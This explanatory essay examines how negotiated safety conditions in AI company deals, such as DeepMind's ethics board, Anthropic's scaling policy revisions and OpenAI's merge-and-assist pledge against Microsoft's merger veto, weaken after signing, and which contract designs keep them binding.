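# Safety conditions in corporate AI deals: how they weaken after signing and what can keep them binding

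## What a safety condition in a deal is, and what makes it enforceable

A safety condition is a term that the parties negotiate as part of a deal and that limits or requires something for the sake of safety. For example, when Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, the purchase came with an agreement that, roughly, an ethics board rather than Google's management alone would control how Google used DeepMind's technology. Other safety conditions require a review before a company releases a new model, forbid uses such as weapons, or restrict what an investor may license to others. They appear in deals to buy, fund or restructure an AI company, or to hire one as a supplier.

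The founders in this example accept a sale they would otherwise have refused, and in return the buyer promises an ethics board. Because the buyer made that promise to the founders, it cannot withdraw it without their agreement, at least on paper. A safety policy that a company writes for itself often covers the same ground (thresholds, reviews, pauses) but has no counterparty.

### A policy that a company can change alone

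Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not get those safeguards ready in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment.

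Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the more demanding measures are among the recommendations. Anthropic will still delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a "highly capable" model, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It will also hold back to match competitors if all of them can make that argument for their own models. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen. It attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on.

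The old pledge bound Anthropic less than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They also note that Anthropic kept all of its existing safeguards in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, concedes that readers could easily take the old policy for a binding commitment to pause and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He also stresses that Anthropic could always revise the text (Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

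The policy differs from a negotiated condition because Anthropic can change it without the consent of a customer, an investor or a regulator. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions issued between April 2 and July 8, 2026. If Anthropic had made the pause pledge in a contract with an investor, it would have needed that investor's agreement to drop it.

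The two can overlap, as when a contract requires a supplier to follow the supplier's own published safety policy. The contract may refer to the policy as it stood on the day of signing or as the supplier may later amend it. The second wording gives the customer very little protection, because the supplier can loosen its obligations by amending the policy.

### The legal forms

Lawyers have several ways to write a safety condition into a deal, and the choice affects what the disappointed side can do later.

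One is a condition that the parties must satisfy before closing, the moment when money and control change hands. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that LexisNexis quotes, defines a condition as an uncertain event that must occur, unless something excuses its absence, before a party has to perform. For example, the founders of a laboratory need not transfer their shares until the buyer has appointed an independent safety board. This is a powerful form while it lasts, because the founders can simply walk away. It expires at closing. If the buyer dissolves the board a year later, a closing condition gives the founders no claim. (English lawyers also use "condition" for a promise so important that its breach allows the other side to end the contract, which is a different thing.)

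A covenant is a promise to do or not do something, usually after closing. For example, a buyer might promise never to use the laboratory's models in weapons. The obligation is ongoing, and the other side can sue if the buyer breaches it.

Parties can also agree that a right will end when a specified event, the trigger, occurs. Under the AGI clause in Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end or change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A term like this can take effect without misconduct, but the parties need a way to establish that the trigger has occurred.

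A governance right gives its holder a say in the decision. The founders might keep a seat on the laboratory's board and a veto over the release of any model above a certain capability. They can then stop a release by voting against it, without having to prove a breach. The right also covers situations that nobody foresaw when drafting the deal. Its weakness is that an owner may be able to replace the board's members or move important decisions elsewhere in the company.

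Finally, a party may merely state an intention, as when a buyer announces that it intends to consult outside experts before each major release. If the parties did not mean to bind themselves, nobody can sue to enforce the statement, and the buyer risks only its reputation by ignoring it. Press coverage can make such a statement sound much like a covenant.

### Five questions about any safety condition

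A condition's strength depends partly on its legal form, but also on who decides whether the trigger has occurred, who can see whether the parties keep the condition, who can enforce it, what the remedy is, and who can waive or amend it.

It is easy to tell whether a condition has been triggered when the trigger is a number in the accounts. In many venture capital deals, control passes to the investor if earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level, and an accountant can check whether they have. AI capabilities are much harder to measure. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took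 so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. When the evidence is this unclear, whoever has the right to decide whether the trigger has been met has most of the power, and may have a stake in the answer. According to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's own justifications for the rewrite was that it had an incentive not to declare that it had passed a threshold, because passing one would set off very costly measures. The same incentive exists in a deal if the party that would lose from the trigger also decides whether it has been met.

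Checking whether a company keeps a condition is difficult when the conduct happens internally, before any product is released. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and most of its staff can read the unredacted text. It must obtain outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Williams and Freund complain that the company will largely be assessing its own work. A party to a deal can negotiate better checks, such as a right to inspect records or appoint an auditor, but it has to ask for them before signing.

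Enforcement depends on standing, the legal right to bring a claim. The parties to a contract normally have standing, but outsiders normally don't unless they are third-party beneficiaries, people whom the contract entitles to enforce it. If a buyer makes its promise to the laboratory it is acquiring, then after closing the buyer owns the company that would have to sue. A promise to the founders personally avoids this problem, provided they are still willing to sue the firm that may now employ them.

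Enforceability also depends on the remedy. Courts in common-law countries usually award damages, which compensate the claimant's own loss, and a founder whose ethics board never met has suffered little loss that a court can measure in money. Specific performance, a court order to do what the party promised, suits a safety condition better, but courts tend to reserve it for cases in which money would not be adequate. Parties to mergers often prefer to arrange security in advance. *Allocating Risk Through Contract* (Coates 2012), a study of merger contracts from 2007 and 2008, reports that escrows, in which a third party holds part of the price, and holdbacks, in which the buyer keeps part of it for a time, were common. These devices mostly secure the buyer's claims against the seller, whereas securing a safety condition would require the buyer to put up the money.

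The people who hold a contractual right can usually waive it or agree to amend it, and they can do so in private. A founder who later needs a larger budget or more computing power from the parent company may have little else left to trade besides the safety condition.

### Why time works against a condition

The party that wants a safety condition has the most leverage before closing, when it can still refuse the deal. By the time a dispute arises after closing, the buyer already has the technology and the seller has the money.

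Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart formalized this shift in 1986, and Hart and John Moore developed the theory in 1990. It starts from the premise that all real contracts are incomplete, because their writers cannot anticipate every situation or describe it precisely enough. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017), the published version of Hart's Nobel lecture, gives the example of a company that builds a power plant next to a coal mine. The two owners sign a long contract on the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs less to mine but more to burn, and the contract does not mention ash. The mine's owner may therefore deliver high-ash coal and can demand a high price for switching to coal with less ash, since the plant has no other supplier nearby. Economists call this hold-up. An asset's owner has the right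 to decide any use of it that the contract leaves open, which Hart calls residual control. A contract that cannot specify what the parties should do therefore has to specify who decides, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains.

The plant's owner can escape hold-up by buying the mine, but the mine's manager, who had owned it until then, loses power. Before the sale she could act on her own ideas. Afterwards she needs the new owner's permission, which the owner can refuse or charge for. "When I become the owner of your mine, you lose power," Hart says in UBS's profile *Oliver S. Hart*. A founder who sells an AI laboratory is in a similar position. The sale contract might require a safety board but leave open who sits on it, which systems it reviews, and what counts as the laboratory's technology once the buyer's engineers have built on it. The buyer makes those decisions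 unless the contract gives them to someone else.

Founders keep some leverage after closing. Hart observes that buying the mine would be worth little if only its current manager could run it, because the manager could then demand a huge raise for any change the buyer wanted. Leading AI researchers may be similarly hard to replace for some time after a sale, and a credible threat to leave together could protect a safety condition better than a lawsuit would. This protection probably fades. Hart cites work by the economist Raghuram Rajan suggesting that start-ups standardise their operations as they mature, so that individuals matter less.

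Longer contracts help only up to a point. *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?* (Coates 2016) found that merger contracts grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages over twenty years, and that at least about a fifth of the growth consisted of new substantive terms, some of them responses to new legal risks. Those lawyers learned from trouble that had already occurred, while the drafters of a condition on future AI systems have much less to learn from. In theory, a contract could instead include a procedure of challenges and fines that induces a party to tell the truth about facts a court cannot verify, as Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999. Hart replies that he knows of no real contract that works this way.

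Another difficulty is that the people a safety condition protects are usually not parties to it. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny examined this problem in private prisons. American governments' contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail, but the three economists argue that they leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff. A company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, while the government or society bears the consequences. In their model, the government bargains on society's behalf and can renegotiate if the harm outweighs the saving. A private AI deal may have nobody to bargain for the public. If a buyer and a group of founders agree to drop a review before release, both may gain, and the members of the public it protected may never learn that it existed.

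### When a changed condition is not a broken one

Businesses routinely amend contracts, often for good reasons. In the theory of incomplete contracts, renegotiation is the normal way for parties to deal with what they failed to foresee. A safety condition written for one generation of AI systems may be useless or even a hindrance for the next. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, and that otherwise it can make it harder to do the right thing. He worries that Anthropic's focus on a few measures to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, may have led it to neglect more ordinary security work.

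Some amendments strengthen oversight. In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Companies can also do more than their rules require. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training, which some people in the industry attributed to an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Anthropic no longer had a general pledge to pause at the time. This is some evidence that a company may still act cautiously after dropping a commitment to do so, although it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

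It also matters whether a company is open about dropping a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the new version of the policy but still thinks it is better to abandon a commitment officially than to break it silently later. Williams and Freund agree that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but they fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

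Assessing a negotiated condition also means checking whether the parties consented to any change. A buyer that promised to maintain a safety board breaches a covenant if it lets the board lapse without asking anyone. If it instead persuades the founders to sign a weaker version, there is no breach, even if the public ends up with less protection.

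## Google's purchase of DeepMind: the ethics board and the failed bid for independence

DeepMind's safety conditions have the longest record of any in AI deals. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google bought it in January 2014 for about $600 million. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking firmer guarantees than the sale had given them, and in 2021 Hassabis told the staff that the attempt was over.

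### What the founders asked for in 2014

The founders wanted an ethics and safety board with authority over DeepMind's most powerful technology, and they wanted Google to keep that technology out of military use. Hassabis also bargained for day-to-day independence and insisted that the company stay in London. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for 1843 magazine, draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources and reports that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity while using Google's money and computing power.

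DeepMind was in a good position to make demands. Facebook was bidding too, so Google could not assume that the founders would accept an offer without conditions. According to Hodson, they did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund the research by designing games. But investors also had a say. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund had put in about $1.85 million at the start for a quarter of the equity, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), and Hodson puts the early investors' return on the sale at 5,000%. Investors in that position would have had little reason to risk the deal over an ethics board.

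After the deal closed, Google was DeepMind's sole shareholder, and DeepMind's leverage came from its people and its reputation. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and Google preferred having them at a partly independent DeepMind to losing them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes also brought Google good publicity while it faced accusations of invading users' privacy. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, was sympathetic to Hassabis. Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company.

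None of this was in a contract, and some of it was temporary. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019. Carrying out their threat to leave would also have cost the founders money, because they had to stay for a set period to collect everything they were due from the sale. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million, and a source close to the company suggested to him that Alphabet had extended that period by two years.

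### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Journalists reported in 2014 that Google had promised an ethics board, but they did not explain its powers. Hodson's article gave the first detailed account. According to a person familiar with the transaction, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, in the year before the acquisition. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's "core AGI technology", whenever DeepMind might create it. The same person said that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of that technology. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board.

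If this account is right, the founders had a signed contract and a governance right over the asset that mattered most to them. But the account of the contract's terms comes from one anonymous source, who may have had an interest in making DeepMind look well protected. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

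Even as the source described it, the agreement had a large gap. The board's power applied to AGI, which did not exist. DeepMind's actual products cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centers and improved battery life on Android phones. If the board controlled only AGI, Google could use these products as it liked without breaching the agreement. The agreement's value also depended on who would decide whether a system counted as AGI. Hodson's sources did not say, and researchers disagree about the definition. If a laboratory improves its systems step by step, there may never be a point when everyone agrees that it has built AGI.

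It is also unclear whether the founders could enforce the agreement. Hodson describes it as a contract between "both parties" to the transaction, which suggests that Google made its promise to DeepMind, a company it now owns, rather than to the founders personally. The founders' seats on the board would have helped them only if the board met and they could win a vote, and nobody has published how many other members it had or who appointed them.

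### One meeting at SpaceX

A safety board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, but the meeting led to nothing. Musk was a natural person to invite because he was worried about AI and DeepMind's founders knew him well. He was also unhappy that Google might control the technology, and in December 2015 he helped found OpenAI as a rival laboratory. After that, he could hardly keep reviewing DeepMind's confidential plans as a board member.

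This episode shows how hard it can be to find independent overseers for a new technology. In 2015 few people outside the laboratories knew enough about advanced AI to review it, and some of those who did could afford to start or fund a laboratory themselves. The parties could have replaced a conflicted member with an academic or a retired judge, but as far as the public record shows, they did not. No account of the case describes a decision by the board about a DeepMind system.

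In January 2016 Hassabis said the board had been convened. The company would not name its members, so outsiders could not judge whether they were independent or ask them what they had reviewed. Secrecy also removed the one sanction available to board members without legal power, which is to resign publicly and explain why.

DeepMind did become more open about ethics as a subject of research. In October 2017 it launched a unit to study the effects of new technologies on society, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the unit's advisers. *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) describes the launch as part of a wider industry effort to ease fears that AI could escape human control. The unit did research, whereas the 2014 ethics board was supposed to have power over what Google could do.

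### Project Mario

With the board inactive, the founders tried instead to change DeepMind's corporate structure, an effort they called Project Mario. Sebastian Mallaby gives the fullest account of it in his book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) and in the magazine Colossus. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates the book as a very good history of DeepMind. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, so the account probably reflects the founders' memory of the talks better than Google's.

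Under the plan, DeepMind would have become a "global interest company", answerable to the interests of the world at large as well as to its investors. Its board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, so neither company could have outvoted the other without at least one independent's support. The design also avoided the main weakness of the 2014 agreement, because a company's board can decide on budgets, releases and customers at any time, without first establishing that a system is AGI.

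The founders also sought money outside Google, and Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, was ready to put in $1 billion. They needed it because DeepMind could not support itself. By Hodson's figures, it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017, spent £200 million on staff alone, and lost £282 million. By 2019 the annual loss had reached £477 million (about $660 million), The Verge reported in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. At that rate Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about a year and a half. His offer was enough to show Google that other investors took independence seriously, but DeepMind would still have had to rely on Google or find several more backers of the same size.

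In 2017 the founders told DeepMind's staff about the planned change, although Google had not signed anything. Google answered the proposal with a marked-up draft, and the negotiations went on for several more years. The founders may have announced the plan to put pressure on Google, which would have had to disappoint hundreds of researchers it wanted to keep if it refused. The announcement also put the founders in a difficult position, because they had led their staff to expect an independence that only Google could grant.

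The talks ended in April 2021. Parmy Olson first reported this in the Wall Street Journal the following month, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the central passage. Hassabis told staff on a video call that negotiations for a more autonomous structure were over. The founders had proposed, among other ideas, the kind of legal structure nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind.

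Google had understandable reasons to refuse. It had bought the whole company and then covered losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the founders were asking it to give up control of the results. An investor who agrees to such terms at the start can pay a lower price to reflect them, but Google had already paid. The founders could offer little in exchange except their continued goodwill. Once Google owned the asset, it could decline to renegotiate, which is the shift in bargaining power that Hart's theory predicts.

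Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Olson identified this body as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Its remit was broader than the 2014 board's because it covered present research as well as future AGI. But its members worked for Google, whose conduct the founders had wanted outsiders to check. According to The Verge, Olson did not report what had become of the original Ethics Board. DeepMind told the site that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

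Operational autonomy meant that DeepMind could choose its research projects and run its own offices. The founders had been asking for the power to overrule Google on how the technology was used, and Google could grant a great deal of operational autonomy without giving them any of that power.

### The promise about patient data

During those talks, DeepMind made a narrower promise to British hospitals. In February 2016 it set up a division, DeepMind Health, under Suleyman. The division developed Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and DeepMind was to earn a fee based on performance. Streams needed sensitive patient records, and many people worried that Google would get hold of them. Suleyman wrote that year that at no stage would patient data "ever be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

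Suleyman also appointed a panel of independent reviewers from British health care and technology. The University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, by someone who worked with DeepMind Health, presents the panel as an ambitious attempt to go beyond what the law required. The panel's members disagreed about how much it could do. Hodson reports that Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, a board member who does not work for the company but shares legal responsibility for it. People familiar with the event said Suleyman scoffed at the idea, but DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it was a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected, because its members had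 no duty of confidentiality and could say openly what they found.

Both had a point. The reviewers could speak freely, so the public got information that the secret Ethics Board never provided. Non-executive directors would have owed the company confidentiality, but they could have voted, which would have been more useful than freedom to speak when Google reorganized the division a year later.

On November 8, 2018, news emerged of a new division called Google Health. Five days later, it was announced that DeepMind Health would become part of it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, according to documents from freedom of information requests that Hodson cites. DeepMind would not say when the merger discussions had begun.

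Hodson writes that Suleyman's promise "seemed to have been broken", and many readers of the original statement would agree, since the team and its product were moving to the company that was supposed to be kept separate from the data. DeepMind read the promise more narrowly. It said that none of its contracts had moved to Google yet, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that turning Streams into a Google service did not allow Google to use the patient data in its other products.

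The two readings differ because hospitals and patients had different protections. By DeepMind's own account, each hospital could refuse to let its contract with DeepMind pass to Google. This was real protection, though a hospital that relied on Streams might find it hard to refuse. Patients had only Suleyman's public statement about accounts, products and services, which did not cover who would own the division or give patients a right to object if the owner changed. Someone drafting such a promise today could require the hospitals' consent before DeepMind moved the staff or the software to another company.

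### The pledge on weapons

The 2014 ban on military use was a private term between the founders and Google. In 2018 Google made a related public promise in its AI Principles, which it published in response to an intense backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles committed Google not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge covered the whole company rather than DeepMind alone, but it had no counterparty, so Google could delete it.

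Google did so in February 2025. Hassabis, who had negotiated the original ban, helped explain the decision in a post on Google's blog, written with James Manyika, another senior executive. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI, including AI that supports national security. Hassabis's part in explaining the decision weakens the idea that the founders would guard the 2014 term, because a contractual right can lapse in practice if its holder no longer wants to use it.

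In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google and three other AI companies. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, but Anthropic refused to drop its own limits.

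Allowing "any lawful purpose" mostly lets the customer and the law decide how the technology is used. A ban on weapons would have excluded some lawful uses, which is the reason to write one. Google's contract contained some restrictions, but Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words". More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider, because they feared uses in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June after months of internal advocacy, including an attempt to enlist Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly gave the deal as their reason for resigning.

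It isn't publicly known whether Google and the founders ever formally waived the 2014 ban, or whether it covers Gemini. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Staff from both groups then built Gemini together, so it is hard to say what a ban on the military use of "DeepMind's technology" would now cover. If the 2014 contract did not define that phrase with such a merger in mind, Google could argue that Gemini falls outside the ban.

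In May 2026 a group of employees at DeepMind's London office launched a bid for union recognition, which Nolan calls the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier AI laboratory. She traces the campaign to the removal of the weapons pledge. A recognized union could negotiate an agreement that Google could not change alone. However, British unions mainly bargain over pay and working conditions, and Google might refuse to discuss its choice of customers. Google has declined to recognize the union voluntarily but has offered talks through ACAS, the UK's conciliation service. The two sides have already disagreed about which staff the union would represent.

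### The 2026 reorganization and influence from inside

On August 5, 2026, Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a set of messages to staff in which Pichai and Hassabis announced a change of leadership. Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google abolished the title of DeepMind chief executive, as Observer notes.

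Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this moves power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One of them called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

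The engineers spoke anonymously and at a time of low morale, after Google had missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, so their account of the atmosphere may be too gloomy. But their conclusion about independence also fits what Google has announced, since DeepMind now has no chief executive. In a later interview with Morris, in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (roughly, "DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves"), Kavukcuoglu said that he still worked very closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on leading language models. He also described reaching AGI first as the company's fixed goal. A company with that goal would have reason to resist any review that could delay it.

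Hassabis has come to believe that influence from inside a company works better than formal structures, and his experience partly supports him. The Ethics Board has no known achievements, and Project Mario took years without producing a signed agreement. By staying at Google, Hassabis came to lead its combined AI research from 2023 to 2026, which let him direct staff and computing power toward safety work without having to prove a breach of contract. His co-founder Legg still leads the laboratory's technical AGI safety teams. An outside board that met a few times a year would have struggled to know the systems as well as they did.

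However, Hassabis cannot pass his informal influence with Pichai on to a successor, as he could have passed on a board seat. In his message to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted the time to "help influence what is to come". According to Observer, he will advise the laboratory's leaders. If AGI is as near as he believes, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement should soon matter for the first time, yet neither he nor Google has said publicly whether it is still in force.

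Insiders can also change their minds, or come to see a problem as their employer does. Hassabis's support for dropping the weapons pledge may reflect a sincere judgment about geopolitics, and circumstances had changed since 2014, but an outsider cannot tell how much his position at Google influenced that judgment. A board with independent members would have required Google to persuade someone who did not work there, though this would not have guaranteed a better decision.

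Dean left Google on the day Hassabis's change of role became public. He and three colleagues are founding Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose). Google will invest in the company and supply its computing. Dean told the New York Times that the company might sometimes make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had sought a similar arrangement in Project Mario, in which Google would help fund a mission-driven company without controlling it alone. But Dean could settle his company's structure before Google invested, while DeepMind's founders were asking Google to give up control of a company it already owned.

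## Microsoft's investment in OpenAI: the merger veto and the AGI clause

OpenAI, unlike DeepMind, defined its purpose before it took money from a large technology company. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit whose board had to put the safety of humanity ahead of the organization's own success. It published a charter in April 2018, and in July 2019 it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Microsoft has since put in more than $13 billion.

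Two safety conditions date from those years. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Its contract with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, said that another term in the Microsoft deal had undermined the charter promise before the deal even closed. The AGI clause lasted until April 2026, when the two companies dropped what was left of it as part of a commercial bargain.

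### The promise to assist a rival

In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years as an example of a trigger. People at OpenAI called this promise "merge and assist", although the word "merge" does not appear in it.

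Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, began drafting the charter in early 2018 and argued for this promise. Suppose Google is six months ahead of OpenAI and wants to spend those months testing its system. Google would lose its lead by waiting if OpenAI kept racing, but it could finish testing without being overtaken by OpenAI if OpenAI withdrew and lent it researchers and computing power. In the extreme case, OpenAI would wind itself down and give Google everything it had. An ordinary company could hardly promise its shareholders this, but OpenAI had declared that its primary duty was to humanity and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI.

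The argument is weaker when there are more competitors. If four other laboratories are close behind Google, Google gains little time when one of them drops out. The promise also helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, which is presumably why OpenAI limited the promise to value-aligned projects.

The promise was legally a statement of intention, and no rival had signed anything, so none could demand OpenAI's help. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a competitor was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, and a company that wants to keep competing can usually find something wrong with a competitor's safety practices. The promise therefore depended on a board that was willing and free to keep it, and the Microsoft deal affected that freedom.

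### What Amodei says he found in 2019

The account of the merger veto comes from a profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in the New Yorker in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that they had obtained hundreds of pages of Amodei's notes on his dealings with Altman.

OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in the spring of 2019, and Amodei had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates. Many people on his safety team feared that Microsoft would insert terms that overrode OpenAI's ethical commitments. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving merge and assist at the top, and Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that gave Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei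 read it aloud to him and then made a colleague confirm it.

This version is based on Amodei's notes and recollections, and Altman says he does not remember the exchange. Amodei is not a neutral witness, since he had come to distrust Altman, left in 2020 to found Anthropic, and now competes with him. If he wrote the notes near the time, they make his account more credible than memory alone would.

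Documents could settle whether Microsoft had a veto. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the companies' 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The veto might not appear there, though, because investors sometimes put such rights in a separate agreement. It is much harder to establish what Altman promised in conversation, or whether he knew about the provision when he denied it.

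The merger veto may also have an innocent explanation. Investors often ask for a say over mergers, because a merger can change what they own. Microsoft's lawyers could have added the term routinely, without thinking about the charter, though its effect on the promise would have been the same.

### How a veto can empty a promise without changing its wording

Suppose some years after the deal Google is closest to AGI, and OpenAI's board concludes that Google meets the charter's test. The board wants to merge OpenAI's staff, models and computing power into Google's project, but under the provision Amodei described, it has to ask Microsoft first.

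Microsoft has strong reasons to refuse. Google is one of its main competitors, and the merger would give Google the technology behind Microsoft's own AI products. If OpenAI's board goes ahead anyway, Microsoft can ask a court to stop it. If the board drops the merger, neither Google nor a disappointed employee has a contract under which to sue. The board will therefore probably keep its obligation to Microsoft and abandon the charter commitment, which it made to nobody in particular, even though the charter's wording hasn't changed since 2018.

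Microsoft might instead demand something in return for its consent, which is the hold-up that Hart described. Or the board might expect a refusal and never ask, and outsiders would not learn that the veto had mattered.

OpenAI could still have kept part of the promise. It could have stopped training new models, published its safety research or let its staff join the leading project. But Microsoft acquired other rights that made it harder for OpenAI to help. It obtained an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020, its lawyers said at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to GeekWire. By 2025 it had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. The charter required OpenAI to help a rival before AGI, while those rights were still in force. Depending on the rights' exact scope, OpenAI might have needed Microsoft's permission to share a model with the project it was supposed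 to assist.

According to the profile, Amodei demanded that OpenAI preserve the clause, and OpenAI did preserve its text. He also needed an exception in the investment contract for any merger or technology transfer that OpenAI made under the charter. One sentence might have been enough, but Microsoft would have had to agree to let OpenAI give its technology to a competitor.

The promise has since weakened further. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a group campaigning over OpenAI's change of corporate form, says that the commitment survived the change in October 2025 along with the rest of the charter. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside, as Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it was unclear which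 document the company would follow. OpenAI's announcements of its October 2025 and April 2026 agreements with Microsoft don't mention a merger veto, which leaves open whether Microsoft still has one.

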